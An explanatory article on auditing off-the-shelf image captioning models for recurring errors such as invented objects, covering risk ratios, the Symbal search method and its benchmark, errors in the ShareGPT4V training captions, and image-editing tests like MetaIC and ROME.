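# Auditing a ready-made image captioning model for unknown systematic errors

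## What a captioning audit is and what counts as a systematic error

An image captioning model is a computer program that writes descriptions of images. Blind people use these models to find out what a photograph shows, and developers use them to caption large image collections to train other models. Most of what the models write is true, but some errors recur. For example, a model might repeatedly mention a handbag when describing street scenes where nobody carries one.

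A captioning audit is a search for recurring errors of that kind. The auditor examines an off-the-shelf model as its developer released it, without retraining it. Users may download the model or access it through a paid service. The audit is difficult mostly because the auditor starts without a list of errors to look for.

### From image to caption

*Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) divides a typical captioning model into two parts. A visual encoder converts the image into numbers, and a language model converts the numbers into text. Training on many captions also teaches the language model which things tend to appear together, so a caption can include words that the image does not support.

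An older system shows where such words can enter a caption. In *Towards Accountable AI*, Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018) studied a captioner with three components. A detector looked for the 1,000 most common words in the training captions and scored each one. A language model, which had no access to the image, then composed the 500 most likely captions from the detected words. A third component chose a caption based on both how well it fit the image and how likely it was as an English sentence. In their example, the language model rated "A man riding skis on a snowy mountain" above a sentence about a man on a snowboard, and the third component had to reverse the order.

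Dedicated captioners are giving way to multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images and can both describe them and answer questions about them. *Modality-Aware Feature Matching in Visual and Vision-Language Applications* (2025), a survey, traces this shift from *Show and Tell*, an early model that wrote captions word by word, to BLIP-2, which joined a visual encoder to a large language model, and InstructBLIP, which handles captioning and question answering through one interface. Commercial providers are also moving customers to multimodal models. Microsoft's Image Analysis service, which includes captioning, is due to close on September 25, 2028, and Microsoft suggests GPT models among the replacements. Google Cloud recommends that users of the captioning feature in Imagen, its family of image models, move to Gemini.

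According to OpenAI's current developer guide, the service divides an image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels for some of its models, which process the squares together with the user's written instruction. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 1,024 squares. Depending on the instruction, the same model will produce one line, a long description or the answer to a question. An auditor of such a model therefore tests a model and an instruction together, and a finding about one instruction may not hold for another.

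### How an audit differs from a benchmark

Researchers who run a benchmark ask every model the same predetermined questions and count the right answers. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) call success on benchmarks a poor proxy for reliability. Models with high scores still fail on individual images that require the tested abilities, and benchmarks cover only some visual abilities. Jain and colleagues want to know which failures remain undiscovered, and no fixed set of questions can answer that.

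Many caption benchmarks are also limited by their scoring, which compares the model's text with a reference caption written by a person. Sarto and colleagues point out that the older scoring methods count shared words without using the image, handle synonyms badly, and treat the human caption as a perfect description of the image. Such a method may lower the score no more for a handbag that isn't in the image than for a harmless change of wording. CHAIR was designed to detect invented objects, but it checks only for a fixed list of objects from COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs. If a model repeatedly invents an object that isn't on the list, its CHAIR score doesn't change.

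An auditor has to work out which false statement to test for, and under which condition, as well as whether the model makes it. An audit therefore gives no score for ranking models fairly, and nobody can say when it is complete. However, a pattern found in an audit can become a fixed test for the next model.

### The stages of an audit

Suppose a charity wants to know whether blind travellers can rely on a captioning app at bus stops. It first defines the use and chooses the test images. These should resemble the photographs its members take, many of which are tilted, blurred or half covered by a thumb, rather than holiday pictures from the web.

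The charity then collects captions, using the same instruction and settings throughout, and records both. It needs a large number of captions to find enough errors. *HalDec-Bench* (2026), a test set for programs that detect caption errors, needed a great many sentences of real model output because most of the sentences from most of the models were correct. The charity uses its captions, edited images, human testers or users' complaints to propose a pattern, for example that the model tends to mention nonexistent handbags when an image shows a bus.

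A proposed systematic error needs to be confirmed on new images, because the images in which a pattern was found will fit it even if it arose by chance. COCO has 80 object categories, so there are 6,320 ways to pair a falsely mentioned object with a different, visible one. If none of these pairs were a systematic error, but each had a 5% chance of looking like one by accident, about 316 would still look like one.

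The charity next judges how severe the error is, which depends on who relies on the caption and whether that person can check it. Mentioning a handbag that isn't there is mostly a nuisance, while a wrong bus number can send a blind traveller to the wrong part of town. The charity then reports the pattern to the developer in a flaw report, a structured account of the fault for those who can repair it or warn users. When the developer announces a repair, the charity tests again and should look for side effects as well as the old error. For example, a model that never mentions handbags would pass a test for false mentions, but it wouldn't help a blind traveller find the handbag she has put down somewhere.

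### Four kinds of error

Suppose a photograph shows two people at a bus stop with a pushchair between them, a bus coming down the road, and a notice on the post that reads "Stop closed". The model captions it "Three people wait beside a shopping trolley as a bus approaches, and a handbag lies on the pavement."

The handbag is a hallucination, because the caption mentions something the image does not show. The trolley is a misidentification, because the model gave the wrong name to an object that is there. "Three people" is a miscount. The missing notice is an omission, because the caption leaves out something the user needed to know. The omission is the worst of the four errors, since the traveller will now wait for a bus that does not stop.

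Researchers draw these distinctions differently. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) use hallucination for any content that the image contradicts or doesn't support, and divide it into invention, mischaracterization, misread text, miscounting and other errors. *HalDec-Bench* has seven types, including wrong positions and wrong directions. In *AGIC* (2025), a paper on a captioning method, hallucination covers only objects, actions and details that are absent from the image. The invented caption contains three hallucinations by the broad definition and one by the narrow, so a reader comparing error rates from two papers has to check which definition each one uses. The narrow definition suits an audit better because it separates errors that the auditor may have to trace to different conditions.

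Omissions differ from other errors because no caption covers everything in an image, so a gap counts as an error only relative to what some reader needs. Mickus and colleagues deliberately exclude omissions because they assess whether the text is true of the image, not whether it is complete. An auditor can't count omissions without deciding at the start what the captions will be used for.

An auditor also has to decide whether hedged statements can count as errors. Mickus and colleagues told their annotators not to mark phrases such as "it looks like" as errors, because they considered expressions of doubt desirable. That rule may be too lenient for a traveller who hears "it looks like a handbag" every morning.

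### When an error is systematic

A single caption that mentions a handbag not in the image is just an error. The error is systematic if captions mention absent handbags more often under some condition the auditor can describe than they do otherwise. The condition may be an object in the image, a property of the photograph such as blur, or the wording of the instruction. *Symbal* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2026) defines a systematic error more narrowly, as a recurring false statement associated with a particular visual feature, which excludes omissions.

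The usual measure is the risk ratio, the error rate when a feature is present divided by the error rate when it is absent. Take an invented set of 1,000 photographs, 50 of which show a bus:

| Images | Number | Captions with a false handbag | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a bus | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Without a bus | 950 | 19 | 2% |
| All | 1,000 | 24 | 2.4% |

The risk ratio is 10% ÷ 2% = 5, so the model is five times as likely to wrongly mention a handbag when a bus is in the picture. Varma and colleagues found a ratio of 3.1 for the same pair of objects in actual captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a publicly downloadable model.

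The bottom row of the table correctly shows that 97.6% of the captions are free of false handbags, but the pattern in the errors appears only when the images are divided by whether they contain a bus. Reading through the errors one by one would hardly help, because 19 of the 24 come from images without a bus. Nushi and colleagues make the same point with a medical system that is 95% accurate and makes most of its mistakes on patients from an under-represented group. For example, if that group made up 8 of every 100 patients and accounted for 4 of the 5 mistakes, the system would be wrong about half of its members.

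The ratio doesn't show how common an error is. Rates of 0.05% and 0.01% also give a ratio of 5, though few users would encounter the error, so an auditor should state both rates alongside the ratio. If no errors occur without the feature, the ratio is undefined. The model also has little chance to invent a handbag in an image that already contains one, so if real handbags are more common near buses, a ratio over all images will be too low. A high ratio doesn't show that the bus causes the error, because images of buses often also contain pavements, crowds and shop fronts, any of which might matter more. Finally, five errors in 50 bus images is a small count, so the auditor still has to calculate a confidence interval and allow for mistakes by whoever judged the captions.

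### Unknown to whom

An error can be new to the auditor, the developer or the published literature, and anyone who claims a discovery should say which. Newness to the auditor is the weakest claim, but it makes the audit a search, because auditors can't write a test for an error they haven't thought of.

An auditor can search the literature to see whether a pattern is already known. Varma and colleagues, for instance, cite earlier work on medical models that tend to report an enlarged heart when an X-ray shows a pacemaker. Finding this link in a new model would be worth reporting as a new case of a known pattern, but that is a smaller claim than finding a new pattern.

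The developer's knowledge is harder to establish, because an outsider sees only what the company publishes. OpenAI warns developers that its models may give approximate counts, misread rotated images and perform poorly on panoramic and fisheye pictures. Google Cloud's *Image understanding* lists similar limitations, including approximate counts and hallucinations on low-quality or rotated images. The developer of one of these models would therefore learn nothing new from a report that it miscounts, but might well learn something from a report that the count is too high by one whenever a mirror is in view.

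OpenAI's list also warns that the model "may generate incorrect descriptions or captions in certain scenarios". That covers every possible captioning error, so it doesn't show whether the company knew of a particular one. It makes sense to call an error publicly undocumented if no public document names the condition under which it occurs, and then to ask the developer about it. Even if the developer knows about an unpublished error, people who depend on the captions may still not know. Companies also learn of errors from outsiders. According to OpenAI's 2023 *GPTV System Card*, blind and low-vision people who tested Be My AI, a photo description tool, found hallucinations and other errors.

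### What black-box access allows

An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, but cannot see its training data or its weights, the numbers set by training. The auditor can still send the same image twice, change one object in it, reword the instruction, or run ten thousand photographs through the model overnight. Jain and colleagues trained one model to find questions that another answers wrongly, and they needed only the second model's answers to do it. Varma and colleagues need even less access because they work from existing images and captions.

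An auditor who cannot see inside the model mainly loses the ability to explain its errors. Nushi and colleagues distinguish when a system fails, which they analyze using the content of the images, from how it fails, which they analyze using signals inside the system such as the detector's confidence. The first kind of analysis works on a black box because people can list the objects in any photograph, but the second requires access to those internal signals. The auditor can show that the model tends to mention nonexistent handbags when a photograph contains a bus, but cannot tell whether the encoder misread a shadow or the language model supplied a likely word. The auditor also cannot check how often handbags and buses appeared together in the training images.

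With a downloaded model, this restriction is partly a choice, because the weights are on the auditor's own computer even if the developer has kept the training data private. The downloaded copy also doesn't change, so other people can repeat the audit on the same files years later.

An auditor of a paid service tests the model along with everything the company has built around it. OpenAI may shrink an image before the model processes it. On the lowest detail setting of GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship, a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels must fit within 512 by 512. This shrinks a handbag 200 pixels wide to about 26 pixels, narrower than one of the squares the model divides an image into. If the caption then omits the handbag, the setting may be the cause. Google Cloud notes that output still varies slightly at temperature 0, the most predictable setting, so an odd caption may not recur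 on a second try. Its models also refuse images that violate its safety policies, which leaves gaps in the collection that are unlikely to be random.

For these reasons, a pattern found in a downloaded model is only a possibility in a commercial service until someone tests for it there. The auditor of a service should record the model's name, the dated version if the company offers one, the settings and the date of the test. Even with a careful record, nobody can repeat an audit once the company shuts the model down. OpenAI has already marked several of its image-reading models for shutdown, and once Microsoft retires Image Analysis, every call to it will fail.

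## Finding patterns in captions a model has already written

An auditor who has the captions that customers saved and the matching images can look for recurring errors without sending the model anything, even after the company has closed its captioning service. The amount of text makes this hard, since 5,000 captions of six sentences each contain 30,000 sentences.

Researchers already had methods for finding systematic errors in image classifiers, which choose a label for each image. Varma and colleagues give the example of a model that recognizes cows in pastures but often misidentifies them on beaches. An auditor can find that pattern by comparing the model's labels with the correct ones and looking for groups of images with many mistakes. Captions are harder to audit because an image has no single correct caption, and a caption can be right about ten objects and wrong about one.

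Varma and colleagues presented Symbal at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. The method takes a collection of images and captions and returns one short phrase giving a false statement that recurs in the captions and another describing a visual feature of the images where it recurs. It uses several other models, including an automated judge that decides whether a statement about an image is true.

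### Finding the false statement

Symbal looks for the false statement first, then the visual feature. One pattern from the study illustrates both stages. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model with the false handbags, also tends to mention a TV that isn't there when an image shows a desk. Its captions of home offices contain sentences such as "A TV is mounted on the wall above the desk". Varma and colleagues don't report how many sentences and images were involved at each step, so the counts in this example are invented, but they give the same risk ratio as the real ones.

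Symbal splits the model's captions into sentences and treats each sentence as one statement. An embedding model then converts every sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. Spherical k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, groups the sentences by these numbers. Sentences about TVs should end up together, whether the TV hangs on a wall or stands in a corner. Symbal tries different numbers of groups and keeps the number that separates the sentences best.

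The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, then receives each sentence with its image and answers 1 if the sentence is accurate and 0 if it isn't. A cluster's score is the average of these answers. In the example, 400 captions contain a sentence about a TV and 130 of those sentences are false, so the cluster scores 67.5%. Symbal selects this cluster if its score is the lowest. A language model then lists the visual features mentioned in each of the cluster's sentences and picks the most frequent one, which is the TV.

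Averaging protects the search from some of the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejects one sentence about a dog and another about a kite, the scores of those clusters drop slightly, while a recurring captioning error lowers one cluster's score a lot. But averaging can also hide an error. Suppose 4,000 captions mention a person and 200 of them are wrong, nearly all because the model mistook shop-window mannequins for people. The cluster about people would still score 95%, and Symbal would probably pass over it. A user can ask for several of the worst clusters instead of one, but that helps only if the cluster about people ranks near the bottom.

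Splitting captions into sentences causes difficulties too. If a sentence lists a laptop, a keyboard and a TV that isn't in the image, the judge should reject the whole sentence, which may then count against a cluster about laptops. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that some sentences make no sense without the one before, and suggest that users include the missing context.

### Finding the visual feature

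The second stage starts with the 400 images whose captions mention a TV. Symbal converts these images into numbers and clusters them as it did the sentences. Suppose one cluster contains 90 pictures of desks and the others contain 310 pictures of living rooms, bedrooms and so on. Suppose also that the judge marks 54 of the 90 desk captions as wrong about the TV, compared with 76 of the other 310. Symbal selects the desk images because they have the worst score. Another model writes a new caption for each one, and a language model picks out the features that these captions mention most often. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the result was a desk, a computer monitor or a keyboard.

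Varma and colleagues check a proposed pattern against the full collection. An object detector marks the images that contain the feature, and the judge marks the captions that contain the false statement. In the example, 250 of the 5,000 images show a desk. The captions falsely mention a TV in 54 of these (21.6%) and in 76 of the other 4,750 (1.6%). The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, is 13.5, the same as in the study.

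This ratio combines two effects. When the invented model mentions a TV, it is wrong 60% of the time if the image contains a desk and 25% of the time if it doesn't, a factor of about 2.4. It also mentions a TV in 36% of images with a desk, compared with 6.5% of images without one. Someone who relies on the captions cares about the combined result, but a developer would want to know how much each effect contributes.

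### A test with planted errors

Nobody knows in advance which patterns a collection of real captions contains, so nobody can say how many Symbal misses. To measure this, Varma and colleagues built SymbalBench, 420 datasets in which they planted a known pattern. They made 360 from COCO photographs and 60 from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports.

The benchmark uses two human-written captions for each photograph and adds a sentence about an object that isn't there, mostly when the image has a chosen feature. GPT-4o supplied 50 templates for these sentences. Some combinations of object and feature are plausible, such as a handbag and a bus, but others are less so, such as an umbrella and a giraffe. In the X-ray datasets, the false statement is one of five diagnoses and the feature is one of five medical devices, such as a pacemaker. The benchmark contains 1.7 million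 image-text pairs, but they reuse the same 4,349 photographs and 2,233 X-rays.

Varma and colleagues controlled the strength of each planted pattern with Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). For two yes-or-no properties, it is

V = |ad − bc| / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

where a is the number of images with both the feature and the false statement, b the number with only the feature, c the number with only the false statement, and d the number with neither. The benchmark has three levels: 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9.

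These levels are high. In the earlier hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs, where the risk ratio for handbags and buses was 5, V is 0.11. To reach 0.3 with the same 19 errors elsewhere, the model would have to invent a handbag in about 13 of the 50 bus images instead of 5. At 0.9, invented handbags and buses nearly always occur together, for example in 45 of the 50 bus images and only 5 of the others. So even the patterns that the benchmark classes as weak are stronger than the handbag pattern, which many auditors would want to find.

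Symbal identified the planted pattern in 63.8% of the datasets when it had no reference captions. The best competitor was GPT-OSS 120B, a language model that received a dataset in a single prompt and had to name the pattern. The results vary a great deal between photographs and X-rays:

| Datasets | Symbal, first guess | Symbal, five guesses | GPT-OSS 120B, five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, no reference captions | 49.2% | 69.7% | 13.9% |
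| Photographs, with reference captions | 41.1% | 51.9% | 17.2% |
| X-rays, no reference reports | 6.7% | 28.3% | 21.7% |
| X-rays, with reference reports | 25.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |

The headline figure counts Symbal as successful if the false statement is among its five guesses and the feature is among another five. An auditor might therefore have to check up to 25 combinations to find the real one. On the first guess, Symbal was right in about 43% of all datasets without references.

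Varma and colleagues report that GPT-OSS identified at most 17.1% of the patterns and describe Symbal as nearly four times as good. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-OSS, which received the images as text and only a sample of each dataset because the rest didn't fit in the prompt. It shows that a single prompt is a poor way to search a large collection, but provides little evidence about other structured methods. The difference is also small for X-rays without reference reports, where Symbal found 17 of 60 patterns and GPT-OSS found 13.

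Most of Symbal's failures on photographs come from the second stage. Without reference captions, it named the false statement within five guesses in 94.2% of the photograph datasets, but the feature in only 69.7%. For X-rays, the figures were 75.0% and 36.7%. Symbal is therefore more reliable at identifying false statements than the features linked to them, so an auditor may do better to take the false statement from Symbal and test a list of possible features directly.

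Reference texts improved Symbal's results on X-rays but worsened them on photographs. A radiologist's report gives the judge information that it may be unable to get from the X-ray. COCO captions are short and leave out most of what is in the picture, which Varma and colleagues suspect is why Symbal did worse with them. A judge that takes such a caption as the truth may reject a correct sentence about a chair because the caption doesn't mention it.

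Varma and colleagues also tried leaving out the clustering in the 360 photograph datasets. The judge still marked every sentence as true or false, and the language model had to find what the false ones had in common. Its first guess at the false statement was right in 41.9% of datasets, compared with 92.8% with clustering. Its first guess at the visual feature was right in 3.6%, compared with 49.7%. A good judge was therefore not enough without clustering, at least with this judge and language model.

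There are several reasons to expect worse results on real captions. Varma and colleagues chose the best combination of models using the same 420 datasets they reported results on, which probably makes its performance look a little better than it would on new datasets. The planted errors are also unusually clean. Each is a template sentence added to a short, human-written caption, whereas a real caption might get the colour of a bag wrong in the middle of a long, otherwise correct sentence. In *AlignBench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2025) criticize other tests of how well text matches images for relying on short captions or rule-based changes, and SymbalBench has both features.

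Each dataset also has only one planted pattern, while a real model may have dozens. *Evaluating Systemic Error Detection Methods Using Synthetic Images* (Plumb et al., 2022) found that methods for finding the blind spots of image classifiers did relatively poorly when a classifier had several. Those methods were different from Symbal, but SymbalBench can't show whether Symbal has the same weakness.

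### Patterns in four downloadable models

Varma and colleagues then had four downloadable models caption COCO photographs and ran Symbal on the captions. They report six patterns:

| Model | False statement | Visual feature | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | TV | Desk | 13.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Handbag | Bus | 3.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Chair | Television | 3.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | TV | Computer monitor | 22.2 |
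| AyaVision-8B | Vase | Couch | 17.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Misread text | Sign | 4.6 |

The false TV appears in both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 (about 7 billion and 13 billion parameters). Varma and colleagues take this as a sign that making a model larger isn't enough to remove such errors. That is plausible, but both models may have learned the error from the same training captions. The ratios also don't show that the larger model is worse, because one compares images with and without a desk and the other images with and without a computer monitor.

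The false TVs may also combine two kinds of error. Several captions in the study list a laptop or a monitor and then add a TV on the wall. The TV is a hallucination if the wall is bare but a misidentification if a second monitor hangs there, so an auditor should look at the images before reporting the pattern.

A couch in the picture may not be the best predictor of when AyaVision-8B mentions a vase that isn't there. In all four captions that Varma and colleagues print, the false vase stands on a coffee table. Perhaps the model adds vases to coffee tables, or to living rooms in general, and couches are just common in the same pictures. An auditor could check by comparing captions for living rooms that have a couch but no coffee table with captions for those with a coffee table but no couch.

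The ratio of 4.6 for the last pattern in the table is weak evidence for Varma and colleagues' conclusion that LLaVA-OneVision-7B struggles to read text, though the conclusion may well be true. Signs usually have text on them, which gives the model more opportunity to misread text. The ratio would therefore be above 1 even if the model read signs as well as it read labels and T-shirts. To show that signs are especially difficult, the auditor would have to compare images of signs with other images that contain text.

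Caption length can affect which errors a repeat of this audit finds. In the four printed captions with a false handbag, the handbag appears in the last sentence or the one before. Someone who asks the same model for a single line might never see it. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026), a newer study that also uses LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO images, prompts the model for a detailed description but stops it after 128 tokens (word fragments). That limit can cut off the end of a long caption, along with any errors there.

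### Errors in captions used for training

Developers also train other models on captions written by models, so errors in those captions can reach people who have never used the model that wrote them. ShareGPT4V is a widely used collection of such captions. To build it, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023, *ShareGPT4V*) had GPT-4 Vision, a commercial model from OpenAI, write captions for about 100,000 images. They then trained their own captioner on those captions and used it to write 1.2 million more.

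Varma and colleagues ran Symbal on 10,000 captions from the collection and found three patterns:

- The captions were 17.2 times as likely to mention a false white tablecloth when the image showed a table.
- They were 121 times as likely to mention a false printer when it showed a computer monitor.
- They were 48.5 times as likely to mention a false black phone when it showed a laptop.

The tablecloth is the least surprising, since a model is unlikely to mention one in an image without a table. The printer and the phone are more useful findings because many desks have neither.

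An ordinary quality check could easily have missed all three. Chen and colleagues asked ten volunteers to compare 100 captions from GPT-4 Vision with captions from their own model. The volunteers preferred GPT-4 Vision in 38.2% of cases and the other model in 35.3%, and rated the rest as comparable. This is good evidence that the two models write equally attractive captions. But if both captions mention a printer that isn't on the desk, a volunteer can't report the error by choosing between them.

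These captions pair monitors with the word "printer" more often than the images justify, so a model trained on them may learn to mention a printer whenever an image contains a monitor. Varma and colleagues warn of this effect and cite earlier work on how models learn such false connections, but they don't test whether any model trained on ShareGPT4V mentions absent printers more often.

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that training on even a small number of captions can change a model. They replaced 3.5% of the data for fine-tuning, the last part of LLaVA-1.5's training, with captions from GPT-4 Vision. The 13-billion-parameter version gained 1.3 points on MMBench, a general test of multimodal models. A similar number of bad captions could presumably make a model worse.

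The captions they replaced may also help explain the false handbags. According to Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's detailed training captions without seeing the images. It had only short human captions and the positions of labelled objects, so it had to make up the other details. One of these captions describes a railway platform with a backpack that somebody may have put down while waiting. LLaVA-1.5-7B writes very similar sentences about handbags at bus stops, suggesting that the bag on the ground belongs to a passenger. This suggests that the model learned the pattern from its training captions, but an auditor would need to retrain the model without them to be confident.

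### How well the evidence supports the patterns

Varma and colleagues state the ratios without the number of errors behind them or confidence intervals, so a reader can't tell directly how much they might owe to chance. For the handbag and the bus, however, the study contains enough information for a rough estimate. A human reader checked the captions of all 215 images with a bus and agreed with the judge on 96.3% of them, which means that they disagreed on eight. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.86. It is defined as

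κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so the chance agreement must have been about 73%. If the reader and the judge reported similar numbers of false handbags, each must have found them in roughly 16% of the captions, or about 34 of the 215. A risk ratio of 3.1 then implies a rate of about 5% in images without a bus. COCO's 2017 validation set, which Varma and colleagues used, has 5,000 images. If they included all of them, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 2.2 to 4.3.

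The handbag pattern is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in a small sample. The same estimate gives a Cramér's V of about 0.09, far below the weakest level in SymbalBench. It is encouraging that Symbal found a real pattern weaker than any in the benchmark, but the benchmark does not measure how many other patterns of that strength Symbal misses.

The very large ratios are less certain than they look. In the chart for the false black phone, the error rate without a laptop is 0.1%, or roughly ten captions in a sample of 10,000. If the judge had missed three false phones in that sample, the correct ratio would be about 37 instead of 48.5. If three of the ten phones were really in the picture, it would be about 69. The pattern would hold in both cases, but the exact ratio depends on a few of the judge's decisions.

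The same model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, chose the clusters with the most false sentences and decided which captions were false when Varma and colleagues calculated the ratios. If it often overlooks small TVs in cluttered offices, it would reject true sentences about them. Symbal would then report that captions falsely mention TVs near desks, and the check would confirm the pattern because Qwen would make the same mistake again. A separate object detector found the desks, but that doesn't help if Qwen is wrong about the TVs. Only an independent judge or a person could tell whether the captions or Qwen's judgments were wrong.

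The human check does this for only one of the nine patterns. If the reader was right in all eight disagreements, and the judge had wrongly reported a false handbag each time, the ratio would fall from 3.1 to about 2.4, which is still a clear pattern. However, the reader looked only at images with a bus, so nobody checked the judge's decisions on images without one, which the ratio also depends on. Handbags are also fairly easy to recognize, so agreement about them doesn't show that the judge can reliably read the small print on a sign.

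Varma and colleagues also calculated the ratios on the same images in which Symbal had found the patterns, so the ratios would probably be somewhat lower on new photographs. The drop may not matter much for a ratio of 13.5, but it could matter more for one of 3.1.

An auditor can check some of the patterns against COCO's annotations, without an automated judge. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* searches captions for the names of COCO's 80 object categories and their synonyms, and uses the annotations to decide whether each object is present. An auditor could check the false handbags, chairs and vases this way. For the TVs, the auditor would first have to find out whether the annotators had labelled computer monitors as TVs, because some of the errors would then count as correct. The method doesn't work for printers, tablecloths or misread text, because none of them is a COCO category. The search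 words also have to be chosen carefully. The study leaves out "table", "seat" and "container" because they often refer to something outside the category.

None of the four models is a commercial service. GPT-4 Vision wrote some of the ShareGPT4V captions, but Varma and colleagues report patterns for the collection as a whole, so the false mentions of printers can't be attributed to OpenAI's model in particular. Symbal could search a paid service's captions just as easily, but Varma and colleagues didn't try this. Their four models captioned only COCO photographs.

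Symbal would miss some systematic errors however good its judge was. It describes each condition by features visible in the images, so it has no direct way to report an error that occurs when something is missing. Varma and colleagues mention a system for detecting collapsed lungs that often fails when the X-ray shows no chest tube. If a captioning model had that problem, Symbal might find the false statement but name an unrelated object as the condition. Asking for features present in the image also makes Symbal more likely to name a bus or a desk than blur or poor light.

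The search does not cover omissions because it starts with the sentences the model wrote. One version of the judge is also instructed to accept captions that leave out details.

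## Editing images to test whether captions change as they should

An auditor can learn from existing captions that a model mentions nonexistent handbags more often when an image contains a bus, but not whether the bus is the reason. An auditor who can send the model new images can change one thing in a photograph and compare the captions. Suppose a street scene gets the caption "Two cars parked outside a shop". The auditor pastes a dog onto the pavement and asks for another caption. The new caption should mention a dog as well as the cars and the shop. If it mentions a cat instead, or leaves out the cars, at least one of the two captions is probably wrong.

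Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and they use it for programs whose correct output is hard to establish. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks that the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. The rule that links the two outputs is called a metamorphic relation. With such a rule, the tester can check a captioning model without knowing the correct caption for any image.

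The rule for comparing captions has to allow for harmless differences in wording. In *Automated Testing of Image Captioning Systems*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2022) first tried an older method that blurs or shears a photograph, or changes its brightness or contrast, on the assumption that the caption should stay the same. For Microsoft's paid Azure captioning service, the method flagged 1,498 pairs of captions, but only 597 (40%) contained an error. Most of the other pairs were presumably two acceptable descriptions of the same scene.

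### Pasting an object into a photograph

Yu and colleagues' method, MetaIC, compares only the objects that the captions name. It first uses an outline-tracing program to cut objects out of photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. It then picks one of these objects at random, resizes it and pastes it into a photograph from COCO. MetaIC makes four versions of each combination. In one, the pasted object doesn't overlap anything, and in the others it covers up to 15%, 30% or 45% of the largest object already in the photograph.

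The captioning system describes the original and the edited photograph, and a language tool picks out the nouns. MetaIC flags the pair unless

objects named in the edited image = objects named in the original ∪ {pasted object}

where ∪ means that the two sets are combined. In one example, the original caption was "a group of elephants walking in a field". MetaIC pasted in a bird, and the new caption was "a group of elephants with a person in a garment". The second caption should have named elephants and a bird, but it named elephants and a person, so MetaIC flagged the pair.

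Another rule covers singular and plural. When MetaIC pasted one cow into a picture of dogs on a beach, the new caption mentioned "two cows".

Yu and colleagues made 1,000 combinations of photograph and object, which gave 4,000 pairs of images for each system. They tested Azure and five research models, including base and large versions of two models called Oscar and VinVL. The table adds up their results for the four degrees of overlap:

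| System | Flagged pairs | Pairs with a confirmed error | Precision | Confirmed errors as a share of all 4,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 3,548 | 3,429 | 96.6% | 85.7% |
| Show, Attend and Tell | 3,854 | 3,781 | 98.1% | 94.5% |
| Oscar, base | 2,895 | 2,650 | 91.5% | 66.3% |
| Oscar, large | 2,743 | 2,516 | 91.7% | 62.9% |
| VinVL, base | 2,594 | 2,284 | 88.0% | 57.1% |
| VinVL, large | 2,527 | 2,165 | 85.7% | 54.1% |

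Precision, the share of flagged pairs that contain an error, ranged from 84.9% to 98.4% across the systems and degrees of overlap. In total, 16,825 flagged pairs contained 17,380 captioning errors. These were misidentifications, omissions and wrong singulars or plurals, but Yu and colleagues don't say how many there were of each.

Two of the researchers read every flagged pair separately, mostly agreed (Cohen's kappa was 0.82), and then discussed their disagreements. They followed COCO's rules for human captioners, which include "Describe all the important parts of the scene". By that standard, leaving out a large pasted object is an error. The false alarms came mostly from comparing nouns. For instance, MetaIC flagged a caption that called a pasted bird a parrot and another in which "person" had become "woman". The researchers checked only flagged pairs, so they can't say how many errors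 MetaIC missed.

Only 120 of the 16,825 confirmed pairs were flagged because of a mistake in the original photograph's caption. Nearly all the rest depended on the pasted object, so it matters a great deal whether the edited images were a fair test.

### The dispute over unnatural images

MetaIC's rule for resizing pasted objects is likely to produce odd pictures. It averages the areas of the objects already in the photograph, giving slightly more weight to the larger ones. If none of them fills 40% of the picture, the pasted object's area is between 0.8 and 1.3 times that average. For example, if a bus covers 20% of a picture and a person covers 5%, the weighted average is about 13%. A pasted handbag would then cover between 10% and 17% of the picture, making it two or three times as large as the person.

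The same research group raised this objection a year later in *ROME* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which shows a horse that MetaIC had put on a roof and a spoon larger than a human. They argue that captions of natural images matter more, because blind users and others mostly need descriptions of real scenes.

ROME removes objects instead of adding them, and fills each gap with a program that continues the surrounding background. Any object named in the new caption must also appear in the old one, and only the erased objects may disappear from the caption. If ROME erases the only object of its kind, the new caption must not mention it. In one example, a photograph of four vases got the caption "A group of colorful vases sitting in a stone window". After ROME erased one vase, the caption mentioned "a group of balls".

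One photograph can supply many tests. With n removable objects, each object can be in both images of a pair, only in the first, or in neither, which gives 3ⁿ combinations. The two images are identical in 2ⁿ of these, leaving 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ usable pairs, or 6,305 for a photograph with eight removable objects. Yu and colleagues erased at most two objects from any photograph and still got 9,250 pairs from 226 photographs.

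Twenty-four people rated how natural 4,000 images looked, from 1 (very unnatural) to 4 (very natural). Unedited COCO photographs averaged 3.56, and images from ROME, which removes objects, averaged 3.33. Images from MetaIC, which pastes objects in, averaged 1.41 without overlap and 1.37 with it. This is strong evidence that removing objects produces images that look more natural to people than pasting them in does.

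The difference also affects how to read the Azure results. Yu and colleagues report that Azure often ignored an object that MetaIC pasted in an unnatural place. In many of its errors, Azure therefore probably left out things nobody would expect to photograph, such as the horse on the roof. A blind user would still want to know about a horse on a roof, but Azure's failure to mention it is weak evidence that the service would miss a horse in a field.

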